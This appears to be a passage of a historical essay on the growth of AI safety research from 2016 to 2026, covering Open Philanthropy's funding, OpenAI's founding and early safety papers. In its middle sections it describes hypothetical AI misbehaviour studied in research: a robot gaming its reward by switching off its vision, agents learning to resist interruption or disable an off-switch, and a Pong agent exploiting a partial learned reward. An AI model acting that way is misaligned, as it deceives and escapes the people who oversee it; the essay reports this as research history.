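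In 2016 Open Philanthropy, still part of GiveWell, decided to make AI risk a major priority for the year. It mainly committed senior staff time, since few projects were ready for large grants. Karnofsky's case depended partly on the prospect of "transformative AI", AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He had changed his mind considerably about the timing during 2015, and put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, because people would try to prevent one, but that the stakes justified the work.

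Karnofsky also thought the field was still neglected. Musk had turned to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on a similar scale, so the worry about crowding had lasted only about a year. He listed several remaining doubts, including that he and his advisers might be in an echo chamber and that catastrophic accidents might be easy to prevent.

### How much the book and the conference explain

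Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the book and the conference mattered to him. He had published his earlier doubts, so he did change his mind, and he had expected the book not to persuade the people whose opinion he was waiting for.

But he was already changing his mind before July 2014. The investigation was open, and what he guessed in June was close to the view he held a year later. Russell's agreement with the book impressed him, but it should not have surprised him much, given what Russell had told GiveWell in February 2014.

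Karnofsky could also have learned that experts had no strong counterarguments by asking them directly. In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers whom it did not know well for a conversation, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and talked to 25 of them. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. Most of the 25 had not spent much time on the question, and those with views were generally supportive. The sample was not neutral, because a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk. A year and a half of publicity about the book and the letter may also have made those who did talk more sympathetic. Still, the conversations addressed the question Karnofsky had been asking since 2007, and he could have arranged them without the book or the conference.

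The decision to make AI risk a major priority also depended on when Karnofsky expected transformative AI to arrive. He wrote that if the chance of it arriving within 20 years had been negligible, he would still have chosen the cause but ranked it lower. He does not credit the book or the conference with changing his estimate. Open Philanthropy worked on the question with technical advisers while deep learning was improving quickly, so he would probably have revised his view without them.

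The book and the conference therefore probably affected when Open Philanthropy entered the field more than whether it did. Without them, it might have made the same commitment a year or two later, though this is a guess. It would also have lacked the FLI competition, which introduced it to applicants, and a ready-made list of research questions.

### The Berkeley centre and the totals since

Later in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, led by Russell. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), this was its largest grant on AI risk yet and brought its total giving to the field to around $7.5 million. The $5.5 million was about sixteen times what Russell had received from FLI, and not far short of what FLI had awarded to all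 37 projects.

The grant fitted Karnofsky's wish for leading AI researchers to take charge of safety work. He had noticed that few people at the dedicated organisations had substantial experience of mainstream AI research. Russell was already worried before the 2014–15 events, so they did not bring him into the field, but they left him better prepared to run a centre, because by 2016 he had helped write the research priorities document and had used his FLI grant to start a line of research.

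Open Philanthropy's commitments reached about $115 million by 2020, according to the figure Oxford cites. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, titled with the organisation's present name, gives $336 million for 2017–2024, or about 12% of its total giving of $2.8 billion. If the two figures count roughly the same kinds of grant, it gave about $220 million from 2021 to 2024. The $336 million figure is approximate because it comes from an outsider's analysis on the forum LessWrong, and the total by late 2026 must be higher. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes.

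### Musk turns to OpenAI

Musk was moving away from AI safety grants while Open Philanthropy was moving towards them. On 11 December 2015 he, Sam Altman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit that would build AI as well as study how to make it safe. According to Fortune (2015), the founders said they would spend up to $1 billion, though slowly at first, on research for non-commercial uses that others could share. The $1 billion maximum was a hundred times Musk's pledge to FLI.

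On May 25 that year, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He asked whether his start-up incubator, Y Combinator, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Two hours later Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it. The first job offers still called the project "YC AI", after the incubator, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

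Musk explains OpenAI's founding differently. When the lawsuit came to trial in April 2026, he testified that he had once asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk said that OpenAI existed because of this insult and that he wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source nonprofit". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls this an "oft-told story".

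Other accounts place the start of the quarrel with Google earlier. In R&D World's timeline *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), Musk spends an hour on Skype, in a closet at a Los Angeles party, trying to talk Hassabis out of selling DeepMind to Google. He fails, then joins a Google "safety council" that meets only once. He decides the council is worthless and starts holding his own dinners about AI safety.

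Musk's testimony needs some caution because he gave it more than a decade later, in a case he wanted to win. He told the court that OpenAI was his idea, but the surviving email shows Altman making the proposal. He also testified that he had deliberately chosen a charity over a business, but OpenAI, his opponent in the case, quotes an email of 20 November 2015 in which he wrote that the structure did not "seem optimal" and that a standard company would probably be better. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had pushed for a for-profit structure and left when he could not have full control. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but its verdict does not settle who thought of OpenAI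 first.

The date of the insult is also uncertain. R&D World puts it at about 2015. The New York Times (2023) interviewed two guests from Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley. His birthday is at the end of June, so if the two men fell out at that party in 2015, Altman's email came first.

Both versions still give Google a central role. Evidence submitted before the trial shows that Musk and Altman came together in 2015 because they wanted to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a 2017 email, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk of his fear that Hassabis could use advanced AI to create a dictatorship, and said they shared it. In July 2026, Musk said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's power but might have sped up the race instead, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant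 to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

Some people in AI safety circles trace OpenAI to the Puerto Rico conference instead, and sometimes to a conversation there between Musk and Hassabis, but without a first-hand source. This is possible, since both men attended, as did Sutskever, whom Musk says he later recruited from Google. But Altman was not there, and his email to Musk more than four months later does not mention the conference. Press reports of Musk's testimony do not mention it either, although it would have supported his argument that he had always cared about safety.

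*Superintelligence* is somewhat more likely to have influenced OpenAI's founding, because Altman publicly praised it three months before he emailed Musk. But his email was about Google, which had bought DeepMind before the book came out.

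## Which researchers joined between 2015 and 2017

AI safety had money and a list of questions, but it was not yet a subject machine learning specialists could work on. MIRI and FHI had done most of the dedicated research, and little of it applied to the systems companies were building. Between 2015 and 2017, a small group of researchers, several of them at Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, found safety problems they could study with standard machine learning methods.

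These researchers' papers and acknowledgements show how some of them came to AI safety. This section calls a link to the 2014–15 events documented if records show that one of the events supplied money, organisers or a meeting place. A link is plausible if contacts or timing suggest some influence, and absent if the work began too early to be influenced or nothing suggests that it was. A researcher with a documented link might still have joined the field without it.

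### Workshops at the main AI conferences

AAAI held a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015, three weeks after the Puerto Rico conference, but the organisers must have started work on it much earlier. *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Wong, 2014) set deadlines for all of that year's workshops: 1 June 2014 for proposals, 18 July for calls for papers and 14 October for papers. If the ethics workshop kept to this timetable, its organisers proposed it before *Superintelligence* was published and issued the call for papers more than five months before Puerto Rico. The conference therefore did not prompt the workshop, although some authors may have read the book before they submitted.

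The workshop drew some people interested in how society should use AI and others interested in how to make a machine behave ethically, according to a speaker who had presented work on verifiably ethical robots (University of Liverpool, *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*, 2015). Walsh edited the papers for AAAI's press as *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (2015).

Two of the papers were by people already working in AI safety. Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote about making an agent indifferent to changes in its goals. Armstrong and three MIRI researchers, including Soares and Yudkowsky, wrote about "corrigibility", which MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes as an agent's readiness to help its operators correct or replace it. So MIRI and FHI researchers were already getting papers into a mainstream AI conference before FLI held its first conference.

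FLI did help with later meetings. It had a small role in a symposium held in December 2015 by NIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Future of Life Institute's *NIPS Symposium 2015* (2015) thanks Richard Mallah, a member of FLI's staff, for helping the official organisers set it up.

The link is much stronger for "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop on 23 June 2016 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York. Open Philanthropy reported that the workshop was supported by FLI's grant programme and seemed to have helped build the field. Jacob Steinhardt, who had gone to Puerto Rico for Open Philanthropy, organised it with five others. The others included Tom Dietterich, who had also been in Puerto Rico and held an FLI grant, and two researchers from MIRI.

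In *CfP*, the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how people could be confident that a system that had worked in the past would keep working with new or hostile inputs. He mentioned self-driving cars and surgical assistants, and wanted AI to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", echoing the title of the open letter. Researchers didn't need an opinion on superintelligence to submit a paper. A follow-up workshop at NIPS later that year featured 29 papers, according to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. CSER co-sponsored it and valued such workshops partly because they gave safety researchers somewhere to publish.

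### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Also in June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out a research agenda for accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group. Their co-authors were Steinhardt, John Schulman of OpenAI and Paul Christiano, who was still at Berkeley. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

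- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but it can't ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out mopping strategies, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
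- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

Their treatment of side effects shows how they turned a vague worry into a problem researchers could work on. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but cannot list everything else it should leave alone. A more general remedy is to penalise the robot in proportion to the distance d(s, s₀) between the room's present state s and its starting state s₀. But this would also give the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything in the room.

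The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This avoids penalising the robot for what other people do, but doing nothing is a poor standard of safety when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. The designer could replace doing nothing with a behaviour already known to be safe, but the result would still depend on how the difference between the two states of the room is measured. For example, a spinning fan could count as unchanging under one measure and as constantly changing under another.

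Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising a robot for having too much influence. The penalty would use a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much information the robot's choice of actions carries about what happens next. A button that cuts power to a million homes scores only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty could also lead the robot to smash a vase so that it could no longer choose to break it later. Amodei and colleagues had no solution, but an experimenter could build each of these failures into a simulation and measure whether a new method avoided it.

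*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites *Superintelligence*, the open letter and the research priorities document, but it doesn't rely on Bostrom's extreme scenarios. It argues that people can discuss accidents productively without them, and that using them could lead to imprecise speculation. It also suggests that practical work on current systems would probably help with long-term risks, which was a reasonable hope but not something the paper could show.

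"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cited three trends as reasons for the work. Reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and systems were acting with more autonomy. None of these reasons depended on Bostrom's book, so the paper is also evidence that progress in deep learning was creating a demand for safety research.

### Interrupting a machine without teaching it to resist

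Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute worked on a problem closer to Bostrom's own. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, they asked how people could interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruptions. The institute announced that the two would present the work in New York at a conference on uncertainty in AI, which opened two days after the ICML workshop.

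Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau gave the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone must shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, if we ignore the time the trip takes. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. A robot that could reach its own off-switch might learn to disable it for the same reason.

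They proposed to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour and not as part of its task. Whether the robot still learns the wrong lesson depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods adjust their estimates towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning, which DeepMind's Atari system used, estimates an action's value by assuming the robot will take the best action available next, whether or not it does. If someone forces the robot to stop, the estimate still reflects the reward it could have received by carrying on. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next, so a forced stop lowers the estimate and the robot learns to avoid places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible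 too.

The proofs for these two methods assume that the robot faces a finite number of situations and keeps exploring all of them, so at first it must sometimes ignore the button. Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designers had already written a correct reward function, and writing one was the problem that worried Bostrom most. They did not know whether every learning method could be made safe in this way.

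"Safely Interruptible Agents" presented a learner that does not come to treat a shutdown button as an obstacle. Newspapers called the result Google's "big red button", though a button is easy to add and the paper's contribution was the learner. MIRI welcomed the work as a new approach to corrigibility. The paper also made the argument about shutdown precise, so researchers who found Bostrom's version too speculative could check the proof.

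### Learning a goal from pairs of video clips

A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tackled goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a reward function. Anyone can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but it is hard to define a good backflip in terms of joint angles. Few people could demonstrate one, particularly with a body shaped like the robot's. Scoring everything the robot does would take a person far too long, because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of practice.

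Their system showed a person two clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the robot trained on the network's predictions instead of a reward written by hand. If the network assigns the clips total rewards R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is:

P(first) = exp(R₁) ÷ [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. If the person chooses the second, training adjusts the network to give that choice a higher probability. The robot keeps practising while the person compares clips of its latest behaviour and the network improves.

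With 700 comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, even though it never saw the true reward. It learned a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. With 5,500 comparisons, it learned a good deal on most of the seven Atari games tested, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The results with human feedback come from single runs, and the researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves, so the evidence that the method can work is stronger than the evidence that it works reliably.

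In some tests, a program took the person's place and chose whichever clip earned the higher true reward. When all of this simulated feedback came at the start, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in *Pong* without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. The network had learned only part of the true reward, and the system optimized for that part. The researchers concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the system learns. Human feedback for a game cost about $36, or five hours of labour at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

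Other researchers had been publishing on learning from preferences since 2011, mostly for much simpler tasks, and Christiano and colleagues did not claim to have invented it. Their contribution was to make it work with deep learning using little human feedback. The method does not solve the harder problem from Christiano's FLI project, where a task is too complicated for a person to judge at all.

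By the end of 2017 researchers could test several of these ideas in small simulated worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes environments that test how agents handle interruption, side effects, reward gaming, safe exploration and distributional shift. After some tuning, two standard learning algorithms earned the visible reward fairly well, but they failed the tests in which that reward left out part of what the designers wanted. The failures were expected, since neither algorithm had a way to handle the problem, but they gave later researchers a baseline to improve on.

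### The first safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI

Researchers' affiliations show safety research moving into companies. In June 2016 Amodei was at Google and Christiano was mainly at Berkeley. By mid-2017 both were at OpenAI and had written "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, a rival company. The affiliations do not show when OpenAI or DeepMind formally set up a safety team or how large it was.

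The table shows what is known about how some of the papers and their authors were connected to the 2014–15 events.

| Paper or researcher | Link | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Documented | An FLI grant supported Christiano |
| Orseau and Armstrong | Plausible | They cite Bostrom's book, but no FLI grant |
| Christiano and colleagues | Plausible | They cite Bostrom and relate their method to the game developed by Russell's group |
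| Dario Amodei | Documented contact, plausible influence | He reviewed proposals for FLI in 2015 |
| Paul Christiano | Documented | He received $50,000 from FLI |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Documented | He attended the conference, and FLI's programme supported his workshop |
| Jan Leike | Plausible | He wrote a 2016 paper with Owain Evans, who held an FLI grant |
| Shane Legg | Documented contact, no sign of influence | His doctoral thesis already urged preparation for superintelligence |
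| Laurent Orseau | Absent | He was publishing on how reward-seeking agents go wrong in 2011 |
| Stuart Armstrong | Absent | FHI published his work on indifferent agents in 2010 |

Amodei's seat on the review panel is weaker evidence than it first appears. He got it as a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, so somebody already thought him worth consulting on the subject. Open Philanthropy thought its involvement in the competition might have increased his engagement with AI safety, but was not confident. Some influence is quite plausible, since Amodei argued for particular proposals in the spring of 2015 and published his own list of problems a year later. But his paper gives other reasons for the work, and he worked at the centre of deep learning, where he could see the trends for himself.

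The evidence about Christiano's grant is firmer, because *Concrete Problems* gives its number in the acknowledgements. Here too, he was interested in safety before he received the money, since he needed a developed idea to win it. He also did a smaller part of his work on the paper as a contractor, including at OpenAI, so he had another source of support. The grant probably gave him more time for safety research, but it is unlikely to have brought him into the field.

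In their acknowledgements, Amodei and his co-authors thanked many other people from the 2014–15 events, including Legg, Norvig and Sutskever, who had all signed the open letter, as well as Dewey, Karnofsky and FLI's Krakovna. This shows how connected the field had become, but people who had come to the subject separately would also form such a network. The papers do not explain how Olah, Schulman or Mané became interested.

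### The researchers who stayed out

Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, four of the best-known deep learning researchers, did not make safety their research focus in these years. Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, so journalists who wanted a sceptic often turned to him. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* complained that many articles quoted Ng, LeCun and a few others as if they spoke for the profession.

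The blog published a list in response, naming eminent researchers who had taken superintelligence seriously, including David McAllester, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton. Several had done so long before 2014, and McAllester had led the discussion of long-term control for the 2009 AAAI panel. Researchers qualified for the list if they either expected superintelligence fairly soon or saw an extreme risk in it, so it includes Hans Moravec, who welcomed the prospect of robots as humanity's heirs. The list refutes the claim that no real expert took the idea seriously, but it does not show which of them wanted to work on safety.

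Slate Star Codex also argued that the two sides were closer than they seemed. The sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was far off and that banning AI research would be foolish, and the leading advocates of safety research agreed with both points. The remaining disagreement was about whether to start safety work early, and it was enough to keep a successful deep learning researcher from moving into safety research.

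David Krueger, a safety researcher who was starting his doctorate at the time, recalled in 2026 that Bengio had moved quickly from something like dismissal to accepting that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably think about it, although more pressing problems came first. Krueger remembered LeCun and Hinton playing down the risk too. But Hinton's conversation with Bostrom in 2015 suggests that he was pessimistic about controlling advanced AI rather than dismissive of the danger. Hinton and Bengio both changed their public positions years later.

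### Etzioni's survey

In 2016 Oren Etzioni tried to measure opinion more systematically by sending a question about superintelligence to 193 fellows of AAAI, senior researchers the society has honoured for their work. Eighty (41%) replied, and by his count 74 of them (92.5%) put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He presented this as proof that experts did not consider it a threat to humanity.

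The figures cannot support that conclusion, because a researcher who expects superintelligence in fifty years may still think it could be disastrous. The 113 fellows who did not reply might also have answered differently, though there is no way to know in which direction.

Allan Dafoe, a research associate at FHI, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, they criticised the design of his survey, called his interpretation misleading and found that his results were similar to those of the earlier survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller. Respondents to the earlier survey gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040 or 2050, depending on the summary, and most expected superintelligence to follow within thirty years. So many of them could have agreed with the fellows Etzioni surveyed that superintelligence was a long way off.

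Dafoe and Russell had an interest in the outcome, since both wanted more work on AI risk. But Etzioni wrote a constructive response and an apology, which the magazine added to his article. His survey is still reasonable evidence that few senior researchers expected superintelligence soon, which helps explain why so few of them changed what they worked on.

### From hostility to polite indifference

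Some researchers adopted the term "safety" without sharing the concern about superintelligence behind it. On 27 and 28 June 2016, the White House's science office and Carnegie Mellon University held a conference on safety in AI. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon warned that a few accidents could frighten the public and freeze AI research. Eric Horvitz called superintelligence the elephant in the room, which amused some of the audience. One attendee thought that most of the others did not regard long-term control as a serious issue. Amodei told them that it was too early to work directly on very advanced systems and that the best preparation was to make current ones safe. The number of researchers who joined the field in 2016 therefore depends heavily on whether this audience is counted.

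Krueger saw a similar change. Before about 2016 he had met open hostility, and he credits *Concrete Problems* and the ICML workshop with giving the subject some legitimacy. Afterwards, when strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. When he asked whether they were worried, they mostly said they hadn't thought about it much. He felt as if people believed he belonged to a cult and were tactfully changing the subject.

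This is one person's memory, a decade later, of people who disagreed with him. But it matches Open Philanthropy's interviews with AI researchers in early 2016, which revealed more inattention than opposition. By then a student could choose AI safety with less risk to their reputation, but an established researcher still had little reason to leave work that was going well. According to Krueger, the next big change came when other researchers saw from large language models that the problems were real.

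## Growth of the field from 2017 to 2026

The data only partly support Krueger's recollection that large language models changed researchers' minds. AI safety grew enormously between 2017 and 2026 on every measure, but the growth sped up at different times. AI researchers' support for safety work had already risen before ChatGPT, the number of safety papers multiplied after it, and the largest jump in funding came only in 2025 and 2026. Each measure also uses its own definition of AI safety, so a figure from one can't fill a gap in another.

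### People

At the end of 2016, MIRI was still the largest technical safety group, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. Seb Farquhar gathered these rough figures for *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), published by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI.

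Stephen McAleese has made the most systematic counts since. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, from 2022, he listed organisations and estimated how many full-time equivalents each had. His totals were 277 in technical research, with a range of 99 to 558, and 86 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. When he repeated the exercise in 2025, he found about 620 in technical research and 489 in non-technical work.

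The number of technical researchers grew by about 31% a year, though some of that growth comes from organisations he had missed in the first list and added to the second. Some entries are too high and others too low. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people and then 40, while a member of Russell's centre at Berkeley said it had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed. People who do safety research at ordinary universities without calling it that are mostly missing.

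McAleese also drew a curve of the field's size back to 2010, but it is much less reliable than his totals. For the 2025 version, he assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so the curve shows when organisations started, weighted by their size in 2025. DeepMind, for example, started in 2010 and had about 30 safety researchers in 2025, so the curve gives it 30 in 2010. He has agreed that the resulting figure of about 50 for the whole field in 2015 is too high.

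Separate estimates made at the time are cruder but a better guide to the earlier years. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, put the number of technical researchers at about 30 in 2017 and 100 in 2022, growth of 27% a year. McAleese's figure for 2022 is nearly three times as high, so combining Todd's 2017 figure with McAleese's later ones would make a change of source look like a boom. Taken separately, the two sets of estimates suggest steady growth, with no obvious acceleration after ChatGPT.

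The AI companies grew faster. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and McAleese estimated that only 15 of them worked in technical safety research. His estimate is probably too low, but Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, also thought that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### Money

By Farquhar's count, AI safety funding roughly doubled each year, from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. He forecast $10.5 million for 2017. He counted money when organisations spent it, and only where they were explicitly trying to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines.

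Musk's grants are visible in this series. Farquhar assumed that FLI's grantees spent none of their awards in 2015 and 37% in 2016. With awards of about $7 million, they would have spent about $2.6 million in 2016, most of the $3.3 million increase in the field's spending that year. No later year in the series shows the effect of the 2014–15 events as directly.

Later estimates mostly count grants when a funder makes them. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of $40 million from donors in effective altruism for 2019. For 2022, it lists about $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, $7 million from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. The total is about $115 million after allowing for some overlap. The FTX fund lasted only from February to November 2022, when the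 cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, and some of its grantees may never have received their money.

Counting by grant also makes single-year totals misleading. It counts the whole of Open Philanthropy's five-year, $11 million grant to Russell's centre in 2021, for example. The totals also leave out companies' spending on their own safety teams, which Farquhar had included and which McAleese estimated at $19 million to $54 million a year in 2023.

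Government funding came slowly, as Russell had expected. The National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy.

Funding has grown fastest in recent years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. The 2024 figure alone is half the total Longterm Wiki gives for 2017 to 2024, so the wiki's total is probably too low. A $160 million grant in 2026 to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, was about fifteen times what Farquhar expected the entire field to spend in 2017.

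Other funders were growing as well. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors, with amounts that add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another. The 2025 total includes $409 million for Coefficient Giving, apparently the sum of two of its funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of those grants, and its programme also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. Even if the 2026 total turns out to be a third too high, funding will have more than doubled in a year.

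### Papers

Estimates of the amount of published safety research differ more than any others because the subject has no agreed definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had to write its own definition, and trained a model to find anything "in the ballpark", including work on algorithmic fairness, explainable models and gender bias.

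On that definition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with yearly output up 315% over the period. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with yearly output up 312% and an especially big rise in 2023. Safety was only about 2% of AI research in both periods because the rest of AI research was also growing.

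These editions don't form a single series. The share of articles with American authors was 40% in the first edition, 30% in the second, and 21% in *AI safety*, ETO's table for 2019–2024. Because the periods overlap, a fall this large probably reflects changes in the data more than a change in who does the research.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a narrower count. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). It counted papers on misalignment and risks from the most advanced systems as safety, separately from those on fairness, reliability and truthfulness. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, though the 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS. The sharpest rise was from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024.

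AI companies need much of this work to sell a chatbot, whether or not they worry about superintelligence. Papers on training models to follow instructions, attacking them to find weaknesses and building safeguards make up 942 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 40%. Only nine papers study "control", or how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. Much of the dedicated organisations' work also does not appear at conferences, because they often publish reports and blog posts instead.

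### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times. In 2016, just under half of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more. The share rose to 69% in 2022 and was 70% in 2023.

The 2022 survey took place in the summer, months before ChatGPT, so most of the recorded change came before the product that supposedly alerted the profession to the issue. The lack of much change afterwards is harder to interpret, because respondents rated how much priority safety research should have relative to its current level. Someone who wanted more in both years may have wanted a much higher total in 2023, when there was already more safety research. The samples also changed, from authors at two conferences in the first two surveys to authors at six venues in the later ones.

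Researchers' forecasts changed abruptly after ChatGPT. Surveys asked them for the year by which there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, the answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the fourth.

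These answers depend on how the question is worded. When the fourth survey asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 56 years later, in 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that AI optimists are over-represented. About 10% of the researchers invited to the fourth survey replied, and the organisers think the respondents under-represent the leading companies, whose staff now publish less.

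People also overstate the result. Aaron Scher of MIRI said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive and permanently lose control of their future.

### The figures side by side

The table puts the most nearly comparable figures together. Dashes mark gaps in the series.

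| Year | Technical researchers, full-time | Money | Safety papers at three conferences | AI researchers who want more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Under 5 | $1.75m | – | – |
| 2016 | – | $6.6m | – | Just under 50% |
| 2017 | About 30 | $10.5m (forecast) | – | – |
| 2019 | – | $40m | 9 (0.3%) | – |
| 2020 | About 50 | $10m–50m | 26 (0.7%) | – |
| 2021 | Under 100 | – | 31 (0.7%) | – |
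| 2022 | 277 | $115m | 48 (1.0%) | 69% |
| 2023 | – | – | 101 (1.5%) | 70% |
| 2024 | – | $168m (Coefficient Giving only) | 370 (4.2%) | – |
| 2025 | 620 | $566m | 744 (6.1%) | – |
| 2026 | – | $1.85bn (expected) | 999 (8.3%, two conferences) | – |

The figures for people and money are not directly comparable across all years. The counts of people are rougher guesses through 2021 and come from McAleese's longer list from 2022. The money figures measure spending through 2017 and grants after that, and the set of funders changes in 2024 and 2025. Only the counts of papers use one method throughout, and they start five years after *Superintelligence* was published.

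### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose and pick up a new task from a few examples. Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 to 26 that year, but numbers this small can change for many reasons. The founding dates on McAleese's 2025 list are a better sign of change. The list has 13 technical groups that started before 2020, three that started in 2020, and 23 that started in 2021 or 2022, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

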